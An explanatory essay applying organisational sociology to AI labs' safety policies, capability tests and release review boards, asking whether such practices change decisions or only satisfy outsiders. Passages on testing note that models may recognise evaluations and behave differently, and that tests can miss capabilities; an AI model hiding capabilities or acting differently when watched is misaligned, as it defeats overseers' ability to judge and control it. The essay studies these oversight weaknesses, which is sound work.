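# Whether safety practices at AI labs are substantive or symbolic: evidence from studies of organisations

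## What does it mean to call a safety practice symbolic?

A safety practice is symbolic when it satisfies an audience without changing how the organisation works, and substantive when it changes decisions or conduct. Sociologists have studied this difference since the 1970s, including in charities and large corporations, and the same question now arises for AI labs, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These companies publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and appoint people to review the results. Outsiders can read the policies but rarely see the meetings where people decide whether to release a model, so they cannot easily tell whether a policy affected the decision. Determining whether a substantive practice also lowers risk requires different evidence.

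### The safety apparatus of a frontier lab

The frontier labs, those with the most capable models, have broadly similar arrangements. The central document is a frontier safety policy, the lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had proposed the idea of such policies. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the lab commits to stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but a Californian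 law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

A lab applies the thresholds by running capability tests, in which staff have a model attempt dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, whatever the plans for release.

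A release review board then reads the results and decides whether to release the model. Its name and powers differ from lab to lab, and what outsiders know of its conduct comes largely from staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release to the public. The conclusions may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

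When the lab releases the model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The lab also gives employees a channel for raising concerns. In version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

METR compares the wording of the policies. All twelve include accountability provisions, but a company can write such a provision with little effort, so its presence alone doesn't show that the company follows it.

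### Two gaps

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the classic account of rules without consequences, described organisations that adopt formal structures because the world around them expects it, while their daily activity follows practical needs. Later researchers mostly understood this "decoupling" as a gap between a formal policy and what staff do day to day, known as policy–practice decoupling.

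Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed the research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and argued that this common understanding obscured a more prevalent and more consequential gap. This gap is means–ends decoupling, in which staff carry out the policy but it has little connection with the outcome that justified it. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) give auditing as an example in a companion article, *Decoupling revisited*. Organisations appoint audit committees and officers, and the audits take place, but the whole activity can sit in its own unit with only a loose relation to the organisation's core goals. Their other examples include recycling and charitable giving. In those cases the "end" is the organisation's main business. For a safety practice the end is safety, so the question is whether the practice makes harm less likely, whatever its effect on sales.

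Bromley and Powell also described when to expect each gap. According to the summary of their argument in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), demands for transparency make an unimplemented policy look like a moral failure, so organisations have reason to implement what they announce. Means–ends decoupling is then more common where outcomes are hard to measure and where insiders champion an outside cause. Ali and colleagues studied responsible AI (RAI) work, meaning company work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related harms of AI products, and judged the field a good candidate for means–ends decoupling. Frontier safety looks like at least as good a candidate, because much of it aims to prevent rare disasters, and it is hard to show that any particular meeting or test prevented one.

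The consequences Bromley and Powell predicted are increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals. None of these alone proves that a practice is symbolic. For example, all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, and a lab that keeps rewriting its rules may be caught in perpetual reform or may be learning.

### One review board, four cases

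Suppose that a lab publishes the following rule. Before any release, a review board examines the results of tests for dangerous hacking ability, and no model goes out until the board finds the safeguards sufficient. The lab and the rule are invented. At least four different states of affairs could lie behind them:

(a) The board never meets. It has members and a page on the company's website, and models go out on the product team's schedule.

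(b) The board meets before every launch, reads the results and writes a memorandum. Executives have already fixed the launch date, and nothing in the memorandum can change it.

(c) The board delays launches, sometimes by months, when a model scores high on a multiple-choice computer security exam. Scores on the exam are almost unrelated to whether a model can break into a defended network.

(d) The board delays a launch when the model, equipped with the tools a capable attacker would give it, breaks into realistic copies of defended networks. Engineers strengthen the safeguards during the delay, and the board releases the model once attacks on those safeguards fail.

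The board that never meets and the powerless board in (b) are both symbolic. The first is the plainest form of policy–practice decoupling. The second has the same gap, since the published rule gives it power over the launch but in practice it has none. This gap is harder to spot because the board does meet and keep minutes.

The classification of (b) depends on what the lab promised. If the rule had required only that a board "review" each model, the meetings would have satisfied it, and the gap would have been between means and ends rather than between policy and practice. A lab can therefore close a policy–practice gap by promising less, without changing its practice.

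A board that has never stopped a launch can still be substantive. If engineers repair their models early because they expect the board to refuse a bad one, the board is changing their conduct. The board in (b) is symbolic because the lab would have released the same models on the same dates, with the same safeguards, without it.

In case (c) the lab obeys its own rule, even though this delays launches, loses the company money and adds weeks of work for engineers. The practice is therefore substantive, but it still fails, because the examination holds back a model that has merely memorised textbooks and lets through one that hacks well but answers quiz questions badly. This is means–ends decoupling, which Bromley and colleagues would call "symbolic implementation", as opposed to the "symbolic adoption" of a policy that nobody carries out. In their vocabulary, then, (c) is symbolic too. The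 narrower use of the word, which excludes (c), has the advantage of separating two criticisms. A critic of the powerless board has to show something about decisions and a critic of the examination something about tests, so evidence for one criticism does not support the other.

Real tests can fall short in less obvious ways than a bad examination. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the dangerous skill, and a model tested without tools may do much better with them. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests, and OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to do so as a lower bound on what the model can do. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this "evaluation awareness"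 may be more common than the company believes. A board could therefore follow its rule conscientiously and still fall into case (c) without knowing it.

Only (d) is both substantive and effective, because the board's decision changes what the company does and rests on a test that tracks the danger. The test does so only to a degree, since no copy of a network reproduces every real network.

The four boards can look identical from outside, because the policy has the same wording in each case and each system card could truthfully mention a review board. Even an audit may not reveal the difference. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for a roughly annual third-party review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review should identify the board that never meets, and might identify the powerless one if the reviewers ask about authority as well as attendance. It would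 not distinguish (c) from (d).

To get further, researchers need either an informant, a person whose account of the organisation serves as evidence, or access to the inside of the organisation. In ethnography, the researcher observes people at work over a long period and usually also draws on interviews and documents. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require this arrangement. Each source is prone to its own errors, so researchers need triangulation, which means checking a claim against sources whose errors have different causes.

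### Safety work and the safety of work

Safety researchers arrived at a similar distinction by studying accidents. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Risk assessments, training sessions and audits are safety work, and they may or may not prevent injury. Rae and Provan argue that because it is extremely difficult to demonstrate that injuries have been prevented, organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead.

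In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Rae explained how safety activities are connected to safety. A safety induction protects a new worker only if it changes what the worker knows, that knowledge changes how the worker acts on site, and those actions make the site safer. People who disagree about inductions are disagreeing about whether these steps happen.

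The review board depends on a similar chain. The tests must detect the danger, the results must reach the board, the board must be able to hold the model back, and engineers must use the time to build safeguards that stop an attacker. When the board never meets, nobody receives the results. The powerless board receives them but cannot act. The multiple-choice examination fails at the first step because it does not detect the danger. All four companies can still show an outsider some safety work, if only a list of board members, and the most diligent paperwork might well come from (b), whose board can only write memoranda.

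Rae gave three reasons why people may do safety work without believing it makes the job safer: it demonstrates safety to outsiders, it lets people show themselves that they care, and it keeps a management system running. He thought some safety work makes a large difference, but there is very little specific evidence to show which parts do. He and Provan had physical injuries in mind, which employers can count. AI labs have no comparable count of the catastrophes their thresholds describe, so they are presumably more tempted to accept evidence of activity in place of evidence of safety.

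### Sincere ceremonies and changing labels

Symbolic practices sometimes reflect bad faith, but not always. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap between the two could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it.

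The people who perform a ceremony may care about it a great deal. Rae's example was the "safety moment", a short statement about safety at the start of a meeting. He had never met anyone who seriously believed that it makes people safer, but it lets them put safety first for five minutes before they make decisions that trade it against other things. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks. Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff at technology companies who were trying hard to change products without the necessary authority or resources. The researchers suggest that the companies may have intended those positions as symbolic. The members of the powerless board could also prepare for days and believe that their memorandum matters, but their effort and belief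 are not evidence that it does. The memorandum could turn out not to matter without anyone having lied about it.

The label also applies to a particular practice at a particular time. A lab could run case (d) for hacking and case (c) for biological weapons while nobody reads the concerns staff submit through its reporting channel. The same announcement can mean different things at different companies. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* followed large American corporations that had announced programmes to buy back their own shares, and found that some carried the programmes out while others left them largely symbolic.

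Practices also change. In recoupling, a policy that had been symbolic comes to govern the work. For example, new executives might give the powerless board a veto, or its members might win one by persistence. A board can also lose its veto. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its frontier safety policy in August 2026, so by then METR's comparison from eight months earlier described a version that was about to be replaced. By November OpenAI was also reporting that it had restructured the systems in which it trains models and cut them off from the live internet. If that account is accurate, a researcher who studied containment at OpenAI in June and another who studied it in November would have seen different practices, and both could have been right even if they reached opposite verdicts.

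## Why do organisations adopt safety rules that do not change their work?

A company that writes a safety rule, appoints people to apply it and then ignores their decisions may be trying to deceive the public. Sociologists and students of regulation have also offered four explanations that do not require deceit. They disagree about who benefits from the rule and what prevents it from changing the work, so a researcher would need different evidence to test each one. Two later field studies followed organisations that began to enforce rules they had previously kept only for show.

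### Structures adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why modern societies contain so many formal organisations. Earlier research had found that organisations often break their own rules and leave decisions unimplemented. This cast doubt on the standard explanation in 1977, which was that departments, rules and charts coordinate complicated work better than informal arrangements do. Meyer and Rowan therefore looked for an explanation that did not assume that work follows the formal structure.

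Their explanation starts with what they call myths, which are shared beliefs that some structure is the proper, rational means to a purpose. Such a belief may be true, but people accept it without checking the results. Laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' idea of negligence spread these beliefs. Once people think that a responsible company has a safety department, a company without one looks negligent, whether or not such departments prevent accidents. One example in the article is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

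Organisations that adopt the structures expected of them gain legitimacy, which brings money and protection. Investors may trust a plan more if it comes with an econometric analysis, even if nobody has read the analysis. If the plan fails, the managers can cite the analysis as proof that they acted prudently.

The structure then interferes with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, following them costs money, and rules from different parts of society conflict. An organisation could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its structure does not suit its work, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan argue that each of these responses has drawbacks. An organisation that promises reform, for instance, concedes that its present structure is not legitimate.

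Decoupling, or keeping formal rules separate from daily work, lets an organisation avoid choosing between them. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not watch it closely. They state goals vaguely or as activities. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients and try to ignore figures on how many they cure. People assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, so the organisation keeps it to a minimum or makes it another ceremony. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking the work. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", because people committed to the ceremony also work behind the scenes to keep things running.

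Meyer and Rowan expected an organisation's formal structure to serve its work where buyers can inspect and judge the product. A government can much more easily examine and discredit a car than a high school graduate. Buyers seem able to judge only some of what AI labs do. A customer can test in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but cannot tell whether a release review prevented a catastrophe. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a lab's rules about reliability should change what its staff do more than its rules about rare dangers do.

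If the theory is right, an observer should find companies with very similar formal arrangements but very different practices, few figures on whether the arrangements work, elaborate displays of confidence, and reluctance to admit inspectors. The twelve frontier safety policies that METR compared resemble one another. This is weak evidence for the theory, because METR had promoted the idea of such policies and companies also copy structures because they are good. The 1977 article supports the theory with illustrations and ends by proposing studies. Later researchers carried out some of these studies, using statistical tests.

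### When courts accept the firm's own forms

When a law is vague, firms have some freedom to decide what it requires. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, started from this point in her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. The American Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work. Employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

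Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, developed this into a theory of "legal endogeneity", in which a law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it governs. Lawyers and personnel officers warn employers about the law and recommend structures such as anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. Employers copy these structures from one another until they look like ordinary good management. Managers then interpret the law in management terms, so they may treat a discrimination complaint as a clash of personalities to smooth over. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers present the grievance procedure as evidence of fairness. Judges accept this evidence, having seen such procedures at other respectable employers, which gives employers a further reason to adopt them.

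Some evidence supports the last steps. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that these structures came to stand for compliance within organisations first and influenced judges' ideas of compliance later. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) statistically analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Act. It found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of a structure without scrutinising it.

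That association does not establish a cause. Judges could have cited the grievance procedure to justify a decision they had already made for the employer, and some employers with good procedures presumably did discriminate less. Either way, the judges had not examined whether the procedure worked.

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor who reviewed Edelman's book, identified three conditions that contribute to the process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who translate the law for firms. She thought all three were especially prominent in financial regulation. At least the first two also apply to frontier AI, because California's Senate Bill 53 leaves large developers to write their own frameworks and nobody can count prevented catastrophes.

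If this theory is right, much of the evidence for it would appear outside the lab. Regulators, judges and insurers would treat a framework, a review board and a system card as proof that a developer had taken care. Their idea of adequate safety would come to match whatever the largest companies already do. The companies would have every reason to display these structures.

The theory explains why outsiders stop checking, but it does not show that any particular procedure fails. In this literature, a "symbolic structure" is one that signals attention to the law, whether or not it works. Albiston's *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) lists questions that Edelman's book leaves for future research, including when such structures might be effective.

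### Checking the paperwork

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep inspectors at a distance, but the number of inspectors grew. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He attributed this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

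Power argues that auditors examine an organisation's own system of control because the work is hard to observe directly. Watching a surgeon or an engineer takes time and expertise, and a single visit reveals little about the rest of the year. Auditors therefore check the paperwork instead of the work, asking whether a procedure exists and whether somebody signed the form. To pass, the organisation produces records that suit this kind of examination, and staff learn to work in a way that leaves the right record.

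Power saw two ways auditing can fail. The organisation may set up a unit to deal with the auditors and leave everyone else's work unchanged, which is another case of decoupling. Or people may organise their work around the audit, pursuing what gets recorded and neglecting the rest.

The review board from the previous section could fail in the second way even if it had the power to stop a launch. Suppose an auditor asks for proof that the board considered every test result, and the board adopts a form with a box for each test. The next year the auditor samples the forms and finds them complete. But an engineer who distrusts one of the tests, because the model behaved oddly while taking it, has nowhere on the form to say so. Eventually the board spends its meetings filling in the form and no longer hears doubts like the engineer's, which are the best reason to stop a launch.

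If Power is right, the volume of safety documents would grow and staff would spend more of their time on them. Auditors would mostly report missing or incomplete records. Serious failures would often happen at organisations that had recently passed an audit.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists the main weaknesses that critics found in the thesis: its focus on Britain, its lack of a theory of the underlying mechanism, and a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Someone who studies only audits that became rituals cannot say how often that happens. Power also changed the emphasis of the theory. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) models how audit trails keep reproducing themselves, and concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful to an organisation's values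 and may enhance them. That seems right for safety records, since an investigator who wants to know who saw a test result, and when, depends on somebody having written it down.

### Plans for disasters nobody has experienced

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied plans for events that had not happened, including a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, a gigantic oil spill and a nuclear attack. He called many of them "fantasy documents", plans that had no chance of succeeding but served organisations and the public as symbols of control.

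When an organisation wants to do something dangerous, other people may want to know how it would handle a disaster. It has no experience of such a disaster, so its planners borrow from something that looks similar. They might plan the evacuation around a nuclear plant as if for a hurricane, though people who fear radiation may behave quite differently. The numbers and timetables they borrow make the plan look expert. The plan reassures the public, and the organisation proceeds. Since the disaster is rare, years may pass before anyone learns whether the plan works.

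One of Clarke's cases did reach that point. Oil companies had plans for cleaning up spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, and Clarke judged the accepted strategies unrealistic. In 2010 his publisher, University of Chicago Press, asked him to comment on the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It introduced his reply, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, by saying that his book's predictions were coming true. Two failures don't show how many disaster plans are fantasies. The criticism of Power's sampling applies here too, since plans that fail spectacularly attract more study than plans that work.

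Responses to disasters can also be symbolic. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something. They generally do not address the real causes, and it is difficult to test whether anyone learned from the event.

A plan that is a fantasy document should be recognisable before a disaster. It would give precise figures without data and rest on a comparison that nobody had defended. The organisation would not have bought the equipment or trained the people the plan requires. Above all, it would never have rehearsed the plan, or would have failed a rehearsal and not revised the plan. Plans for unprecedented events are always uncertain, so uncertainty alone does not make a plan a fantasy document. A lab with a written procedure for shutting off a stolen or misbehaving model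 could rehearse it on an ordinary weekday and time it.

### How a ceremony becomes binding

Meyer and Rowan described the decoupled organisation as stable. Two studies from 2010 found organisations in which it was not.

Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* reports two years of ethnography in an urban elementary school in the United States. Schools were one of Meyer and Rowan's leading examples of organisations that do not inspect their own work, which makes this a demanding case for their theory. Teachers at the school had long taught much as they liked, and the official accountability rules had little effect on their teaching. Then a new principal, who believed in accountability and had the authority to enforce it, began watching lessons and holding teachers to the standards. Accountability was already an accepted ideal at the school, and the change came from her supervision.

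The teachers called the result "turmoil". They had lost their autonomy and no longer knew what to expect from a working day, and many turned against the principal. Hallett's study is therefore evidence that decoupling had benefited the staff. The study doesn't provide evidence that the children learned more after recoupling, because people can follow a rule without achieving its purpose, a problem known as means–ends decoupling.

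András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* describes a slower route, in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal, calculation-based method of allocating its budget, but its older officials disliked the method and continued to allocate money by their own judgement, keeping the calculations for show. To make the show convincing, the agency hired young, professionally trained staff who could do the calculations, and these recruits believed in the method. As they grew in number and rose to senior posts, the agency began to allocate money by calculation.

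The change was easier to observe in the school than in the agency. In the school, one person used authority that her post already carried, and the change was quick and the conflict open. In the agency, the believers arrived without authority and gained it over years, so a researcher would have had to follow recruitment and promotion to notice the change. An AI lab might hire a respected scientist to make a powerless review board look credible, and the scientist might take the job seriously. On Tilcsik's account, that matters only if people like the scientist eventually reach positions where they decide about launches. AI ethics staff who try to get their companies to act on their principles often believe in those principles but do not yet have that authority.

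Each study covers a single organisation, so they show that recoupling can happen but not how often it does. The change did not depend on a new rule in either case, so someone who compared only the text of the rules before and after could have missed it. Anyone who works from published documents could miss similar changes for the same reason.

### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations of symbolic rules predict a long, well-made safety document with little information about whether it works. They also predict that companies' documents will look alike, whether because companies seek the same approval, copy what courts accept, prepare for the same auditors or borrow the same reassuring plan. A long policy with no evidence of results therefore does not favour one explanation over the others.

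These explanations have different implications for an outside inspector who wants to spend a month inside a lab and see how it decides on releases. Meyer and Rowan would expect the lab to refuse or to arrange a tour. Edelman's theory suggests the lab would be more welcoming if the inspector brought a checklist based on what labs already have. Power's account suggests the lab would hand over so many records that the inspector would spend the month reading them instead of observing decisions. Clarke's work is most relevant if the inspector asks to watch the lab put its emergency plan into operation. If Hallett or Tilcsik is the better guide, the inspector should return in three years to find out who then has the power to delay a launch.

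More than one explanation may apply to the same lab, because the explanations concern different parts of the process. A vague law could lead a lab to write a framework, and an auditor could then reduce the review board's work to filling in forms.

These explanations also tend to assume that policymakers want companies to follow the rules they promote. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) point out that decoupling theory normally makes this assumption, and they question it in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*. A government may want to be seen to regulate without wanting the costs of regulation. In that case, a symbolic response from companies gives the government what it wanted, and weak inspection is deliberate.

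A more basic objection is that "decoupling" can be claimed of any organisation, since no company follows all its rules. A theorist can interpret refusing inspection as avoidance, welcoming it as ceremony, and any later improvement in conduct as recoupling. Meyer and Rowan invite this objection when they write that organisations both minimise inspection and ceremonialise it, because that covers nearly every response to an inspection except taking it seriously.

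Decoupling, properly stated, predicts a gap between rule and practice that outsiders cannot see and that persists after the people in charge know about it. Ordinary imperfection gives no reason to expect either feature. In a hospital with a hand-washing rule, nurses will break the rule when they are rushed, and some will forget it. If the managers count the lapses, move the sinks closer to the beds and count again, they are trying to enforce an imperfect rule. If they put up more posters before each official visit, never count the lapses and show no interest when a doctor offers to do so, they are managing what visitors see and leaving the practice as it is.

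The theory can be tested because it predicts differences between organisations, or between rules within one organisation. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the gap between rules and work should be smaller where results are easy to measure. If a lab neglected its rules on billing and server reliability as much as its rules on dangerous capabilities, bad management would be a likelier explanation than the theory's. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for corporate social responsibility, between companies that limit the gap between means and ends and companies that fail to.

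This reply preserves the concept of decoupling but rules out many casual uses of the term. One broken rule at one lab is not enough to show decoupling. A critic also has to show that the people in charge knew of the breach and let it continue, or that the lab keeps comparable rules when outsiders can check the result. Even then, the gap between rule and practice might have another cause. Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* drifted into danger while following their procedures in good faith.

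## How have researchers told the two apart in other industries?

Vaughan based her view of the *Challenger* launch on a close reading of one organisation's records. This kind of study can show how people came to a decision, but not how often other organisations decide in the same way. Other researchers have compared hundreds of organisations, some of which had adopted a programme, on an outcome that the organisations could not report as they pleased. These comparisons can show whether the adopters did better, though they rarely show what happened inside them.

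### Pollution after a promise to pollute less

In the 1980s the American chemical industry lost much of the public's trust, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes called for companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, which had not expelled any member for falling short.

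King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members of the programme cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used a federal register, in which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals, to follow 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

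To compare very different factories, the researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the official thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year. A factory's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate, and a company's score was the average over its factories, weighted by their size.

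Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year in the main company-level model, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. The difference was not statistically significant in a second model, which compared each company with itself over time. That model relied on companies joining or leaving, and few did during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

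Company-level estimates show that after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care, but by only about 2 among members. Looking at members alone would have made the programme seem successful, because the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade and many members could truthfully have reported large cuts since joining. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

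The study has several weaknesses. The factories report their own emissions, although the law requires them to and the trade association has no influence over the figures. Members may have reported more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The main company-level model also explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a factory installs new equipment and then stay level for years.

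The result also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Some members may have signed the codes and ignored them, which would be policy–practice decoupling. Others may have carried out every listed practice with no effect on toxic emissions, which would be means–ends decoupling. King and Lenox point out, for example, that a company could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. A researcher would have had to visit the factories to tell which kind of decoupling had occurred.

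The industry later tightened Responsible Care. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the study by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. He also concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial compliance checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

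### Which companies keep their promises

King and Lenox compared the average member with the average non-member, but some members presumably took the codes seriously. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies keep a promise to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The companies had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the federal environmental regulator, which offered lower penalties in return.

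Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when the regulator was watching them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's existing sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

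Regulators do not choose at random which facilities to watch, so the closely watched ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Inspectors also find more violations where they look harder, but this should make closely watched facilities look worse, so it does not easily explain why they looked better. The findings about companies' motives are less certain, because Short and Toffel inferred motives from the circumstances in which a company made its promise, and a manager may volunteer this year because they expect a threat next year.

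Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found similar variation among companies in China certified to International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. All of them had passed an audit, yet they chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. This is compatible with Short and Toffel's finding that threats were associated with broken promises, because the threats in their study came before the promise and may have prompted it, whereas the Chinese companies expected penalties for failing to comply afterwards. A company may make a promise only to end a threat and still respond to a penalty for breaking it.

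### Diversity programmes and who became a manager

Lauren Edelman explained why judges accept an employer's anti-discrimination structures as evidence of fairness, but she did not establish which structures work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly tested seven of them with data from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They measured outcomes using the reports that large employers must file with the federal government each year on the race and sex of their workforce. They also surveyed the same workplaces about when each structure had started and stopped. About two thirds of the employers they approached took part, and the typical workplace supplied 25 years of data.

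Kalev and colleagues sorted the programmes by the problem each was meant to solve. Diversity training and the evaluation of managers on diversity aimed to change managers' attitudes or behaviour. Mentoring and networking programmes were for women and minority staff who lacked contacts. Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff made somebody responsible for progress. The researchers used a statistical model to compare each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as industry, could not explain the result.

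The number of women and black men in management rose most broadly after an employer made somebody responsible for diversity. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Training and evaluations were the least effective, and no general increase followed them. By 2002, 39 per cent of the workplaces offered diversity training, while 19 per cent had a diversity committee and 11 per cent had full-time diversity staff. A programme's popularity was therefore a poor guide to its effect. Training and the other programmes worked better at employers that had also made somebody responsible for the results.

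These findings suggest that not every committee or special post is merely symbolic. Kalev and colleagues explain them using the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an executive who wants a specialised goal pursued should appoint a specialist and give that person authority. When diversity is everybody's job, managers who also have production targets may neglect it.

Something else that changed at the same time could explain the results. An employer might create a committee in the year when its executives decide to promote more women, and the model would then count those promotions as an effect of the committee. The federal reports also put almost all managers into one category, so a workplace could improve its figures by promoting women only to the lowest rank of management. Some economists suspected that employers had simply relabelled jobs as management, but Kalev and colleagues got the same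 results after removing the few workplaces with sudden jumps.

Two studies of affirmative action show how easily a researcher can misjudge a programme. Among 89 state agencies in California, those with affirmative action programmes desegregated their jobs more slowly than the others, but they had been more integrated to begin with and so had less room to improve. Jonathan Leonard studied 3,091 federal contractors and found that virtually none met their written hiring goals. The goals still had an effect, because employers that set higher ones changed more. So a published target may influence a company's decisions even if the company misses it every year.

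### Following the rules to disaster

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after take-off on a cold morning in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned the evening before about the cold. The accepted explanation was that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly overridden them.

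The sociologist Diane Vaughan recalled in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that she at first took a similar view, seeing the case as a typical example of misconduct, in which people break rules to reach their organisation's goal. She then spent a year on the official inquiry's technical appendices and some 5,000 pages of testimony from its hearings. About halfway through, she realised that she "had made a tremendous mistake".

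She had closely analysed the three most controversial apparent violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Members of the inquiry had been shocked, for instance, that managers "waived" safety requirements. To them the word suggested recklessness, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure. They had mistaken compliance for a violation because they did not know what the organisation's own terms meant. Outsiders who study safety practices usually worry about the opposite error, mistaking a symbolic practice for a substantive one.

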